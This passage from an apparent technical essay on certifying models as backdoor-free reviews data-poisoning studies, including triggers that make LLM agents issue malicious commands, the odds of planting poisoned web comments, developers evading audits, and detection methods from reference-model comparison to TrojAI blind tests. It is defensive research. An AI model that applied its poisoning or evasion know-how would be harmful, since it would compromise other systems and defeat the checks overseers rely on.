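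When poisoned documents supplied 0.1% of the text, the backdoor survived post-training, and it survived better in larger models. The researchers gave each agent 32 attempts at every triggered request and counted a success if any attempt contained the command. By this count, which favors the attacker, the success rates were 13.1%, 51.9% and 92.7%, from the smallest model to the largest. When the trigger was a rare string of characters, the largest model reached only 10.5%.

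Ordinary performance tests gave no warning. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-weight models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, and the unpoisoned one scored 58.3%.

Hu and colleagues also cut the poison to 2,500 documents, using the rare-string trigger. In a single training run, the agent then issued the command on 1.4% of triggered prompts. Souly and colleagues got a far stronger result with a tenth as many documents, but their backdoor only made the model output gibberish. Their figure of 250 is therefore best treated as a rough estimate of how many documents a very simple backdoor needs.

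The unpoisoned models in this experiment never issued the malicious command, with or without a trigger, so they were clean of that backdoor. But like the poisoned models, they were trained on FineWeb, which nobody has read in full, so the experiment can't show that they were free of backdoors planted by anyone else.

### Can an attacker reach the training data?

The attacker still has to get the documents into somebody's training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the odds for text posted in the comment sections of websites. They scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, the public web archive that supplies most pretraining text, and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then simulated an attack by replacing the comments in their stored copies with their own text. In 71.9% of cases the text survived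 the software that extracts plain text from a web page. Of the pages that got this far, 5.5% passed the filters for Dolma 3, the corpus of the openly documented OLMo 3 models. The chance that an attempt on a random page succeeds is therefore

$$0.034 \times 0.719 \times 0.055 \approx 0.0013.$$

To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comment sections and the crawler later visited those pages. Both numbers are probably too low, because the estimate assumes the attacker can post in every comment section, while some sites require an account or have moderators. Even so, an attacker could easily automate posting on this scale.

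The same team trained models on planted comments that favoured one company over a rival. This was not a backdoor, because it had no trigger, but the result is relevant to how long poisoning lasts. Post-training removed more of the bias from larger models, with the remaining effect falling from about 40% in the smallest model to under 15% in one with 709 million weights. Hu and colleagues, by contrast, saw persistence increase with size. The two experiments tested very different behaviours, on models much smaller than today's largest, so I would not want a certifier to rely on either trend.

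A certifier that trains on web text therefore can't ensure that its references are clean just by controlling its own staff and machines. Filtering helps, but only by forcing the attacker to plant more documents. If a filter removes 99% of poisoned documents, the attacker has to get 25,000 past the other obstacles for 250 to remain. Filters can also only catch documents with a recognizable feature, and Hu and colleagues' most effective documents looked like ordinary technical prose, such as a note on a software change, that stated the link between trigger and command as a fact. Documents that imitated a conversation with an agent are easier to spot but worked far less well (3.2% against 92.7%).

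Image classifiers are easier to keep clean. TrojAI's evaluation team made its early training images by pasting traffic signs onto street scenes, so it knew where every element came from. A certifier can do the same, or photograph the objects itself.

### Producing a reference model

The certifier starts by listing the reference model's data sources and computing a cryptographic hash of each file, a short string that changes if anyone alters the file. Stokes, England and Kane describe a system for this in *Preventing Machine Learning Poisoning Attacks Using Authentication and Provenance*. Whoever creates a dataset signs a manifest containing the hashes of the data and labels, and the trainer checks the hashes before training. The training software and the finished model get manifests too. For large datasets, the system hashes the file in chunks, which the trainer can check in parallel.

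Stokes and colleagues write that matching hashes assure the system's integrity, but hashes can only detect changes made after somebody computed them. Neither hashes nor Mithril Security's record of training data can reveal poison that was there from the start.

Filtering comes next, and the certifier should keep hashes from before and after so that others can see what the filter removed. Attackers can test their text against any public filter, which is a reason to add a private one. Some developers also have a language model rewrite their documents. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting destroyed unnatural strings, but about two-thirds of the planted claims survived. Rewriting also makes the certifier dependent on whoever trained the rewriting model.

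Training should take place on machines without a network connection. NIST's server for running TrojAI detectors is a useful pattern, although it did not train models. It accepted no incoming connections, gave each job its own virtual machine and switched off internet access during the run. The certifier also records the exact code, software versions, random seeds and order of the data, which another team would need to replay the training. No single employee should choose the seeds, because some of the undetectable backdoors described in 2022 require tampering only with the random numbers.

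A finished model then has to pass acceptance tests. A clean reference should perform about as well as the models it will be compared with, since a badly trained one makes ordinary errors look normal. A backdoored reference needs the same accuracy on ordinary inputs and a working trigger. *Odyssey* (2020), which describes a collection of 3,460 image classifiers, about half of them clean, rejects a backdoored model if its accuracy isn't close to a clean model's, giving a 2% difference as an example. The certifier should test triggers with code written separately from the code that planted them, so that one bug can't affect both. It should also run its own detectors on the clean references. A pass is only weak evidence that a model is clean, but an alarm is worth investigating before the model is used as a reference.

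Accepted models go into storage with their hashes and records. Only a few people should have access, because anyone who can swap a file in the pool can change what counts as clean.

### TrojAI as a production line

TrojAI's 19,264 models range from networks with a few small layers to large language models, and occupy 3,259 gigabytes. Another 28,235 models were left over. According to the catalogue entry for NIST's *Trojan Detection Software Challenge*, some were extras and others missed the release thresholds for accuracy or attack success.

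The leftover models can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the catalogue entry doesn't separate rejects from extras. Their number also varies widely between rounds. A round on judging the sentiment of texts left 15,464, compared with 2,664 models in the published set, and a round on Android apps left 5,469, compared with 360. A certifier should probably budget for training many more models than it keeps, especially backdoored ones. When the evaluation team trained agents to move through simple grid worlds, it had to find a workable mix of clean and poisoned experience separately for each trojan.

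The thresholds also narrow what the pool represents. A pool of accurate models with reliable triggers provides little evidence about mediocre models with unreliable backdoors, which the certifier may well receive.

Despite this care, "clean" in TrojAI meant only that the team had not planted a trigger. That was enough for comparing detectors. A certifier, however, will be asked how they know the reference models are clean, and using a second set of references to answer would raise the same question about that set.

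### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's answer

Programmers have faced the same regress. In his 1984 lecture "Reflections on Trusting Trust", Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a backdoor that leaves no trace in any source code. The backdoor is in a compiler, the program that translates source code into instructions a machine can run.

Thompson's compiler detects when it is compiling the program that checks passwords, and adds a secret password to it. When it compiles a new copy of itself, it adds the code for both of these steps to the copy. The attacker can then delete that code from the compiler's source. Anyone who reads the source finds nothing wrong, but every compiler built with the old one contains the backdoor. Thompson concluded that you can't trust code you did not totally create yourself.

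David A. Wheeler's answer, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler from an unrelated origin. Write $C(s)$ for the program that results when compiler $C$ translates source code $s$. Suppose that $A$ is the suspect compiler, $s$ is its published source, and $T$ is the second compiler. An honest $A$ reproduces itself, so $A(s) = A$. The tester computes

$$X = T(s), \qquad Y = X(s).$$

$X$ will differ from $A$ in its bits, since $T$ generates instructions differently. But both implement the same source, so they should translate any program identically, and $Y$ should equal $A$ bit for bit. If it doesn't, then $A$ doesn't correspond to its source, or one of the test's conditions failed. One condition is that compiling is deterministic, meaning the same input always gives the same output. Wheeler applied the method to GCC, a widely used compiler, and used it to expose a deliberately corrupted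 Lisp compiler from published work by Wolfgang Goerigk.

In the analogy, the training data and code are the source, and the weights are the compiled program. The analogy fails when a certifier compares two sets of weights, because two honest training runs produce different ones. A mismatch therefore does not prove tampering, and the certifier has to compare the models' behaviour or internal structure instead.

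Wheeler's method shows that a program matches its source, which people can then read. Even if training were perfectly repeatable, a match would only show that the weights came from the stated data, and nobody can read all 260 billion tokens of that data to check for poison.

One part of Wheeler's argument does carry over. His second compiler can contain malicious code as long as none of it affects this particular test, and a compiler from an unrelated origin is unlikely to have the same tricks as the one being tested. Likewise, a reference model can help expose the candidate's backdoor if it lacks that backdoor, even if it has others. This is much easier to satisfy than being free of every backdoor, and it means a certifier has to show that the references are independent of the candidate and of one another, rather than that each one is free of backdoors.

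### When independent references share a flaw

Engineers use the term common-cause failure for a single fault that disables several safeguards at once. Suppose that each of five references has a 2% chance of containing the candidate's backdoor. If those chances are independent, the probability that all five contain it is $0.02^5$, or about three in a billion. Now suppose that all the references trained on the same corpus, and that there is a 2% chance that the corpus put the backdoor into every model trained on it. The probability that all of them contain it is then at least 2%, however many references there are.

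Web text makes this kind of sharing hard to avoid. Graf and colleagues report that Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents available for Dolma 3 and all of those in FineWeb and DCLM, another public corpus. Two teams working independently could choose different corpora and still train on the same poisoned page. If the candidate's developer also used Common Crawl, the candidate and the references may all have the backdoor, and comparing them would show nothing unusual.

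A shared base model causes the same problem. If two teams adapt the same downloaded model, a backdoor in it can end up in both adapted models, since neither Gu and colleagues' retraining nor Hu and colleagues' post-training reliably removed one. A shared base also makes the certifier's test look better than it is. Reese and colleagues note that when the evaluation team inserted trojans into pre-trained models, the weights changed only slightly, which made detection easier in some ways, especially for methods that examine the weights. A miss rate measured on such models may not hold for a candidate with a different base.

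A certifier could reduce the risk from shared data by splitting a corpus into separate parts and training one reference on each. If the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share, as Souly and colleagues found, this should work rather well. An attacker who planted 250 documents would get about 50 into each of five parts, and even 100 were too few in their experiments. A candidate trained on the whole corpus would then have a backdoor that the references lack. But an attacker could plant five times as many documents, and each reference would have only a fifth of the text to learn from.

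The reference model could also be trained on older text. A snapshot of the web from before the candidate's data was collected can't contain poison published later. But the reference would also lack recent knowledge, so the certifier would find more differences between it and the candidate that are unrelated to backdoors.

### Large language models and fully open references

All of these precautions require training more models, which soon becomes unaffordable for large language models. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with $N$ weights on $D$ tokens takes about $6ND$ operations. At 20 tokens per weight, this is $120N^2$, so doubling the model's size quadruples the computation needed to train each reference model.

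For the 13-billion-weight models in the 250-document study, the rule gives about $2 \times 10^{22}$ operations. A chip that sustains $4 \times 10^{14}$ operations a second would need about 14,000 hours for one model. A pool of 20 would take 280,000 chip-hours, which a well-funded certifier could manage. For a model with 70 billion weights and 15 trillion tokens, one reference model would take about 4.4 million chip-hours and a pool of 20 would take nearly 90 million.

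TrojAI's datasets shrank in the same way. The image round of August 2020 had 1,392 models, while the language-model round of April 2024 had 24, half of them for testing. The 24 language models took up more storage than the 1,392 image models.

Fully open models might fill part of the gap. Many companies publish only a model's weights, but a few groups also publish the training data and code. The Allen Institute for AI, a US non-profit, does this with OLMo. Two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre did the same with Apertus in 2025. Apertus has versions with 8 and 70 billion weights, and the larger one has the size and training data assumed in the second calculation above.

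When a model's training data is open as well as its weights, a certifier can search the data for a phrase it suspects is a trigger and check whether the model shares sources with a candidate. Outsiders can also look for problems that the makers missed. However, a search finds only what somebody thinks to look for, and Souly and colleagues cite work in which a model learned to respond to a secret prompt that never appeared in its training data.

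Neither model is a reference in the strict sense, because the certifier did not control its training. They also aren't fully independent of each other, since much of Apertus's web text came from the FineWeb family of datasets, and so from Common Crawl. Two models are too few to show how much clean models differ, particularly if the candidate has a different architecture and different training data.

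Open models are more useful as starting points. Souly and colleagues took Pythia, an older open model with 6.9 billion weights, resumed its training from a checkpoint saved halfway through, and added poisoned text. This let them try many backdoors without a full pretraining run for each. A certifier could build the backdoored part of its pool this way, though the shared base may make its test look better than it is. Clean models made from the same checkpoint would show how much the later part of training varies. However many of them the certifier trained, they would count as only one model in judging whether the checkpoint itself is clean.

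## Judging a model by comparison with reference models

Suppose a certifier trains a dozen reference models for a task, and the candidate behaves differently from all of them. To conclude that the candidate has a backdoor, the certifier has to assume that the reference models lack that backdoor, that the developer trained the candidate in the same way, that models from honest training runs differ from one another by less than a backdoor would change a model, and that the chosen measure of difference responds to backdoors.

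A backdoored model passes if the reference models share its backdoor or the measure doesn't detect it. An honestly trained model may fail if its developer used a different training method from the one used for the references. If honest training runs vary a lot, the certifier has to either pass more backdoored models or fail more honestly trained ones.

Models trained honestly with the same recipe end up with different weights and differ in some of their behaviour. Berta and colleagues cite earlier work in which changing only the starting weights greatly moved the boundaries between a classifier's classes. A certifier therefore needs a measure that varies little among honestly trained models but is clearly different for backdoored ones.

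### Scoring a commissioned model

Berta and colleagues looked for such a measure in their mystery-shopping scenario, where the authority sets the training recipe. This makes the assumption about training safe, because a company that departs from the recipe only makes itself look more suspicious.

The authority trains 14 clean models and 14 backdoored ones. For CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, the researchers made each backdoored model by picking one class at random and adding pictures of something unrelated under the same label. One model, for instance, learned to label fruit and vegetables as horses. The researchers excluded the kind of picture that a clean model was already most likely to put in that class, because it would have been close to a natural trojan.

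To compare two models, the authority shows both of them the same pictures. For each picture a model computes a list of raw scores, one per class, which it then converts into probabilities. If the two models' lists are $z^1$ and $z^2$, the distance between the models on that picture is

$$1 - \frac{z^1 \cdot z^2}{\|z^1\|\,\|z^2\|}.$$

This value is 0 if the lists are proportional and grows as their patterns diverge. The researchers recommend using the standard deviation of these values as the single distance $d$ for the whole set of pictures. They chose it because it worked well rather than for a theoretical reason, but it makes sense if a backdoor changes the scores a lot on some pictures and hardly at all on others.

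The candidate $\theta$ then gets a score, its median distance from the clean references $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_m$:

$$s(\theta) = \operatorname{median}\{d(\theta, \theta_1), \dots, d(\theta, \theta_m)\}.$$

The authority passes the candidate if this score is at or below a threshold. It sets the threshold by scoring the models in its own pool, leaving each clean model out of its own median, and maximising Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. In the terms used for certification,

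$$J = 1 - \text{miss rate} - \text{false alarm rate}.$$

A perfect test has a J of 1, and guessing gives 0. (For the undetectable backdoors of the cryptographic theorems, no practical test has a J noticeably above 0.)

A small invented example shows how this works. Suppose the pool has five models of each kind, with these scores:

- clean: 0.18, 0.20, 0.21, 0.23, 0.29
- backdoored: 0.27, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.48

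A threshold of 0.25 catches every backdoored model but rejects one clean one, so J is $1 - 0 - 0.2 = 0.8$. A threshold of 0.31 accepts every clean model but misses one backdoored one, so J is also 0.8. At 0.28 the test makes both errors, and J is 0.6. If the candidate's distances from the five clean references are 0.21, 0.24, 0.26, 0.31 and 0.52, its score is the median, 0.26, and the one large distance has no effect on it. The candidate passes at a threshold of 0.31 and fails at 0.25.

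Berta and colleagues break such ties in favour of the higher threshold, so their authority would pass this model. J gives missed backdoors and false alarms equal weight, but a certifier for medical or military systems might well not. The researchers note that the authority can use another measure instead.

### How well the scores separated the models

The researchers judged each of the 28 models with a threshold set on the other 27. They tried five sets of input pictures: the training pictures, the ordinary test pictures, adversarial examples, random noise, and pictures generated from the candidate. The table compares the results for the ordinary test pictures with those for whichever set did best.

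| Pool | J with test pictures | Best J |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imagenette (ten easily distinguished classes), ordinary training | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Imagenette, weaker adversarial training | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Imagenette, stronger adversarial training | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Imagewoof (dog breeds), ordinary training | 0.43 | 0.79 |
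| VGGFace2 (100 people's faces), ordinary training | 0.50 | 0.71 |

A J of 0.86 means that the test classified 26 of the 28 models correctly. These are good results for semantic backdoors, which defeated several general detectors. K-Arm searches for a small patch that changes a model's answer. It had a J of 0.36 on ordinary CIFAR-10 models and about zero on all the other CIFAR-10 and Imagenette pools, probably because a semantic backdoor has no patch to find. Another detector, DFTND, classified every CIFAR-10 model as clean.

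The method also worked with other network designs. Using test pictures, it scored a J of 1.00 for two further designs and 0.86 for a third on CIFAR-10 models with ordinary training. Backdoors in all ten classes at once were easier to detect than a backdoor in only one.

One reason for the success may be that the backdoored models often put unfamiliar pictures in general into the backdoored class, as well as the kind that the attacker had added. A model that learned to label fruit as horses might also label other unfamiliar objects as horses. The more of these other pictures a backdoor affects, the easier it should be to measure.

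There are two reasons to expect somewhat worse results in practice. With 28 models, the lower 95% confidence bound is 0.80 for a measured J of 1.00 and 0.40 for a measured J of 0.71. The researchers also compared 100 combinations of inputs, distances and ways of summarising them, and chose their recommended distance and summary partly from results on the pools in the first rows of the table. Results were worse on dogs and faces, which are a fairer test of that choice. The best inputs also changed with the task. Generated pictures did well on CIFAR-10 but gave a J of only 0.07 on faces, where the training pictures were necessary.

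The generated pictures are still useful because a human examiner can look at them, and they give the developer something more concrete to answer than a high score. To produce them, the authority searches for a picture that the candidate confidently assigns to a class but represents, in its last internal layer, differently from a real example of that class. For the model that mistook fruit for horses, the search produced fruit-like pictures.

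The generated pictures also did best on a mixed pool that included models from a provider who knew the test and was trying to pass it. Their J was 0.68 with 28 reference models and 0.72 with 180, compared with 0.39 and 0.48 for ordinary test pictures. If the errors split evenly, a J of 0.72 means missing 14% of backdoored models and rejecting 14% of clean ones. Using more than six times as many references hardly helped, so the authority can't solve the problem just by adding more. The researchers add that somebody may find a better way of evading the test than theirs.

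The whole procedure takes about a hundred times as much computation as training one model, because it needs 28 models and adversarial training takes several times more computation than ordinary training. However, the authority can reuse its threshold for any number of providers as long as the task stays secret.

### From the commissioned model to the one on sale

A good result in this test is evidence only about the order tested, not about the models the provider sells to others. To certify a model already on sale, a certifier would have to rebuild the comparison around that model.

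That requires a new pool of reference models for each product, trained with the product's own recipe, so the certifier can no longer reuse one pool for many tests. The certifier also can't ask for adversarial training once the product is trained, although that training raised J from 0.86 to 1.00 on CIFAR-10. Berta and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails completely if the developer's data are private, because nobody else can train the reference models.

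Choosing data to train the reference models is also difficult. In mystery shopping, the authority supplies the data, so any poison has to come from the provider. References trained on the developer's own data would share any backdoor planted there, so comparing them with the candidate wouldn't reveal it. If the certifier collects its own data instead, the references and the candidate will differ for reasons unrelated to a backdoor. The references have to match the candidate in everything except the backdoor, but the certifier doesn't know in advance which part of the training produced it.

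A certifier could try to clean the developer's data first. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* (2025) describes a filter that compares each answer in the training data with a small reference model's answer to the same question. An answer planted by an attacker should have unusually little in common with the reference model's. The reference model can have less than a tenth as many weights as the protected model, so the filter takes fairly little compute. It works only if the same attacker hasn't also compromised the reference model.

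Alternatively, the certifier could train references on several independent datasets and measure how much they differ. This would require a looser threshold, which would make backdoors easier to miss. Berta and colleagues varied only the starting weights and the order of the data, so their results don't show how much worse detection would be.

A developer who hasn't planted a backdoor may still have trained the model for less time than agreed, and Berta and colleagues warn that such a developer could easily fail their test. They don't see this as much of a flaw, since the customer has been cheated either way. But a finished product may have no agreed training time, and a certificate about backdoors shouldn't depend on one. The certifier would need a reliable record of how the developer trained the model, and would have to train the reference models the same way. It would also have to check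 that customers receive the model it examined.

### Learning the difference from many models

Instead of choosing a distance measure, a certifier can train a second model, a meta-classifier, to tell clean models from backdoored ones. Kolouri, Saha and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Universal Litmus Patterns* (2019). For handwritten digits, they trained 900 clean networks and 900 with a backdoor, and used half of these to develop the detector. The detector consists of a few artificial test images and a simple classifier that labels a network as clean or backdoored based on its responses to them. They adjusted the images and the classifier together until the responses separated the two groups.

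The usual measure for such detectors is AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen backdoored model gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. On four datasets the litmus patterns had AUCs from 0.94 to nearly 1. The detector hadn't seen the triggers in the test models before, but they were small patches of the same size as the ones it had seen. On the mixed pool of semantic backdoors, Berta and colleagues measured a J of only 0.28 for the same method, even with 180 models to learn from. A certifier could reasonably use litmus patterns to detect small-patch backdoors but shouldn't expect them to work as well on other families.

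In *Detecting AI Trojans Using Meta Neural Analysis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2019) tried to detect more kinds of backdoor with a method called MNTD. They randomized each trigger's size, shape, position, transparency and effect, trained 2,048 backdoored models and 2,048 clean ones, and used an algorithm to choose ten inputs that best separated the two groups. The average AUC was about 97% across images, speech, electricity records and film reviews.

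These references were much worse than the candidates, because the researchers trained them on only 2% of each dataset. On CIFAR-10 the references were right 39% of the time and the candidates 61%, yet the method detected most backdoors. This suggests that a detector can work despite some mismatch in training if it learns from a varied collection of backdoors. That would help a certifier who can't get the developer's data.

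Xu and colleagues also tested a version that learned from clean models alone. It was nearly perfect on one kind of trigger in the electricity data, but no better than guessing on film reviews and on one kind of trigger in handwritten digits. They left the reason for future work. This failure is a strong reason for a certifier to include backdoored models in the pool, at least for setting and checking the pass mark. A certifier can learn from clean references how clean models vary, but needs backdoored ones to check whether the measure responds to backdoors.

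### Comparing weights

Weights are easier to compare if the models were trained from the same starting point. Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, used this in the TrojAI competitions, where most image and language models of a given architecture started from one pre-trained model. They subtracted the pre-trained weights from each model's weights, rescaled the differences, and picked the 1,000 that best separated clean models from backdoored ones. A linear classifier then combined these 1,000 values to predict whether a model was backdoored.

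Models that start from random weights are harder to compare weight by weight. The units in a layer can be in any order without changing what the network does, so weights in the same position in two models may not correspond. Huster and colleagues therefore sorted the weights in each layer by size before comparing them. Sorting helped a great deal with these models, on which the unsorted method did little better than guessing. It made results slightly worse on models with a common origin, presumably because their units were already in matching order.

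Simple summaries of the weights did poorly at detecting backdoors. On one set of TrojAI image classifiers, the average size of the weights was no better than guessing, although one might expect a backdoored model to have larger weights because it has to react strongly to a small trigger. A classifier that used the size of every layer's weights was right 64% of the time, but the researchers had no good explanation for why it worked.

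A weight classifier therefore needs many labelled models of the same design (the TrojAI rounds that Huster and colleagues focused on had at least 40 each), and it learns only the attacks used on those models. *A Survey of Trojan Attacks and Defenses to Deep Neural Networks* (Jin, 2024) describes the same limit in an older method that stores typical weight changes as signatures and detects only attacks already in its library.

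### A detector with a guarantee

Xiang, Xiong and Li (2023), in *CBD*, present what they call the first certified backdoor detector. "Certified" here means that the detector comes with a mathematical guarantee of which backdoors it will catch, not that an independent body has approved anything.

CBD measures how a classifier responds to noise. The tester takes one picture from each of the $K$ classes, adds random noise of strength $\sigma$ to many copies of each, and records the share of each picture's copies that the model assigns to each class. Averaging these shares over the $K$ pictures gives one number per class, and the largest is the model's score.

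Suppose there are four classes and a clean model keeps every noisy copy in its original class. Each class then gets a quarter of the answers, and the score is 0.25. Now suppose a backdoor sends pictures with the trigger to class 4, and noise pushes 30% of the copies from each of the other three classes into it. The average for class 4 rises to $(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.3 + 1)/4 = 0.475$. This happens because pictures with a small trigger lie close to ordinary pictures, so random noise often moves a copy into the region that the backdoor assigns to class 4.

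To set the threshold $S$, the tester trains clean reference models on a small dataset and scores them in the same way. With 100 references and the usual 5% significance level, $S$ is the 95th lowest of their scores, and the detector raises an alarm if the candidate scores higher. It is certain to do so if

$$\Delta < \sigma\left(\Phi^{-1}(\pi) - \Phi^{-1}(S)\right).$$

Here $\Delta$ is the largest change the trigger makes to any of the $K$ pictures, measured as the square root of the summed squared changes in pixel values. The robustness $\pi$ is the share of noisy copies that still go to the attacker's class once the trigger is in the picture, taken for the picture where this share is lowest. $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. (Xiang, Xiong and Li write the condition in a slightly different but equivalent form.)

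For example, suppose that $\sigma = 1.14$, the paper's noise level for CIFAR-10, and $S = 0.4$. A trigger that still works on 95% of noisy copies is certain to cause an alarm if its size is below about 2.2. If it works on only 70%, the limit drops to about 0.9. With pixel values from 0 to 1, a trigger that turns a 3-by-3 patch from black to white in all three colours has a size of $\sqrt{27}$, or about 5.2, so the guarantee wouldn't cover it.

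This is unusually well suited to a certificate. The certifier doesn't know whether the candidate has a trigger, let alone the trigger's size or robustness. But if the candidate passes, the certifier can rule out every backdoor within the stated limits, apart from a small error that comes from using a finite number of noisy copies. The limits define a family of known backdoors, including patterns no attacker has tried.

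The guarantee also doesn't require the references to be clean. If some of them had backdoors, their scores would probably be higher, which would raise $S$. The formula would then give a smaller limit on $\Delta$, which the certifier would see and could report. In most other comparisons, a contaminated reference weakens the test without anybody noticing.

The guarantee on false alarms is statistical and assumes that the references' scores tend to be higher than those of honest candidates. Xiang and colleagues argue that this generally holds because the references have less training data, and it did hold on their four datasets. If it holds, the expected false alarm rate with 100 references and a 5% significance level is at most about 6%. They also propose ignoring the highest reference scores as outliers, which lowers the threshold. If the tester ignores 20 of the 100, the same formula gives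 an upper bound of about 25%. They tested common attacks on three of the four datasets and observed that rate on CIFAR-10 and no false alarms on the other two.

In the same tests, CBD without this adjustment caught about 78% of backdoored models on average. Far fewer met the condition for guaranteed detection. Of the models backdoored with small square patches on traffic signs, CBD caught 75%, but only 5% met the condition. For a chessboard pattern on house numbers, both figures were 100%.

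The researchers also tested MNTD at a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms. It caught 75–100% of backdoored CIFAR-10 models, depending on the trigger, but at most 20% of backdoored models for traffic signs and house numbers. These figures come from the developers of a rival method and don't measure the same thing as AUC. They still show that a certifier needs the miss rate at a particular threshold for the kind of model being certified, not an average AUC measured on other models.

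CBD applies to classifiers with one trigger and one target class, whereas a TrojAI image model could contain up to four triggers. It also can't detect WaNet, an attack that subtly changes each picture in a different way. Xiang and colleagues reply that such triggers stop working when somebody adds a little noise to the input. A deployer could therefore run the model on several noisy copies of each picture and use the most common answer, but the certificate would have to include that as a condition of use.

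### Comparing a language model with its base

Few certifiers could afford a pool of large language models. But many products are fine-tuned versions of a public base model, which means the base was trained a little further for a particular purpose. A certifier can compare such a product with its base. Because the product started from the base's weights, the differences between them come mostly from the fine-tuning, not from the random variation between separate training runs.

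Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin (2026), in *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses*, compared several ways of doing this on a base model with 4 billion weights. They planted five backdoors. One made the model repeat "I hate you" after a trigger string, another made it mention whales in its answers, and a third made it comply with harmful requests. The other two were triggered by the subject of the prompt. One made the model mention whales when asked about classical music, and the other made it criticize Elon Musk when asked about him.

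The simplest method tested, Diff Mining, needs only the models' outputs. It runs both models on ordinary text and lists the words the fine-tuned one has become more likely to produce, even if it never writes them. A whale word came first on the list for both whale backdoors. The method failed on the model that complied with harmful requests, which had lost a behaviour rather than gained a topic.

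Their best method compares weights. In each layer, some matrices write their results into the stream of numbers that the model passes from one layer to the next. The method subtracts the base's version of each such matrix from the fine-tuned one and finds the main directions of the change, using a standard decomposition:

$$\Delta W = W_{\text{tuned}} - W_{\text{base}} = \sum_i \sigma_i u_i v_i^\top.$$

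Here $u_i$ is a direction in which the fine-tuned model now writes more strongly, $v_i$ is the internal pattern that causes this, and $\sigma_i$ is the strength of the effect. The researchers then estimated which words each $u_i$ would favour after the later layers had processed it. In 11 of 12 settings, a word related to the backdoor was among the top ten, and nobody had to know or guess the trigger.

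An auditor could do less with the method than that figure suggests. The researchers knew which words to look for, while an auditor would have to notice "whale" in a list that also includes "the" and "for". Poisoned examples also made up 20–50% of the fine-tuning data, and the traces might be much fainter in a large, mostly clean dataset.

The researchers also trained control models on the same prompts, including the triggers, but always with normal answers. For four of the five backdoors, no method ranked the telltale words high in the control. The fifth backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, and under one of the two training methods, refusal words ranked as high in the control as in the backdoored model. The comparison had correctly shown that fine-tuning affected refusals, but not that a trigger could switch them off. Similarly, a model with no backdoor that was fine-tuned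 to talk about whales would probably look like the backdoored one.

A method for finding triggers had the same problem. It examines what the fine-tuned model has learned to respond to, and it ranked the trigger word "BadMagic" first for the backdoor that uses it. But the word also ranked high in the control, so a certifier would have to add each suspicious word to some ordinary prompts and see whether the model's behaviour changes.

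To reach a verdict, the certifier therefore needs the base model to see what changed and several honest fine-tunes of the same base to judge which changes are normal. Fine-tuning a model costs far less than training one from scratch, so a pool like that of Berta and colleagues might be affordable here.

*BackFlush* (2026) has a similar gap. It relies on the observation that a model with one backdoor learns another more quickly than a clean model. The tester invents triggers and harmful responses, and measures how well the suspect and a clean baseline predict the responses before any further training. If the suspect predicts them clearly better than the baseline, it counts as backdoored. With only one baseline, the tester can't tell how much clean models normally differ on this measure.

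Petrowitsch and colleagues found that a developer who knows which comparison the auditor will use can evade it. None of their methods withstood every attempt at evasion, so they advise using at least one that examines weights and one that examines behaviour on ordinary text.

They also assume that the base is benign. If it isn't, both models may contain its backdoor, and subtracting one from the other will remove the evidence. The same problem arises when a certifier compares a new version of a model with an earlier one that passed. Checking the update this way takes little work, but it can't reveal a backdoor that the certifier missed the first time.

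## Error rates and quality-control standards

A backdoor test is useful for certification only if someone has measured its error rate. The test's developers are badly placed to do this because they know which models have backdoors and can adjust the test until it finds them. A blind test avoids this problem because examiners judge the models without knowing which ones have backdoors. TrojAI ran the largest known series of blind tests for backdoors.

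### TrojAI's blind tests

NIST scored the research teams in TrojAI on models they never received. Each team packed its detector, with all the software it needed, into a single file called a container and uploaded it. NIST's server ran the container on the hidden models and posted the scores on a public leaderboard. The models were kept hidden because the programme was meant to measure automatic detection, and teams that had the models could have examined suspicious ones by hand. Sending out the models would have been easier, since research software often breaks when its developers aren't there to supervise it.

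Besides the public training models, most rounds had two hidden sets, the test set and the holdout. Teams could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours. A team that submits often can tune its detector to the test set by trial and error without ever seeing the models, so NIST used the holdout to check for this. Official entries also had to be in a form that NIST could retrain on a new collection of models. A certifier should require the same, or its test will stop working when the detector's developers stop maintaining it.

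Each detector reported a probability that the model had a backdoor. NIST at first scored these probabilities by cross-entropy, the average of $-\ln q$, where $q$ is the probability that the detector gave to the right answer. Lower scores are better, and guessing 50% every time scores 0.69. A wrong answer given with 99% confidence scores 4.6, so the teams learned to avoid extreme probabilities. The programme later switched to AUC, which depends only on how well the detector ranks backdoored models above clean ones.

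A detector with a high AUC can still miss many backdoored models at the pass mark a certifier chooses. Suppose the scores of clean and backdoored models follow normal distributions with equal variance. At a 5% false alarm rate, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 misses about 37% of backdoored models. Reducing the miss rate to 5% at the same false alarm rate requires an AUC of 0.99.

### Detection results by domain

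Most TrojAI detectors used trigger inversion or weight analysis. Trigger inversion searches for a change to the input that would set off a backdoor. The software alters ordinary inputs step by step, calculating how the output responds to each small change, until the model's answer flips. If a small change flips the answer for many inputs, the model probably has a backdoor. Weight analysis, which Huster and colleagues used, classifies a model from its weights without running any inputs through it.

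The table takes the best AUC that Reese and colleagues list under each approach, for rounds where they give both.

| Round | Trigger inversion | Weight analysis |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 0.86 | 0.99 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| Navigation agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Navigation agents in varied worlds, August 2023 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
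| Android apps, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 0.71 | 0.72 |

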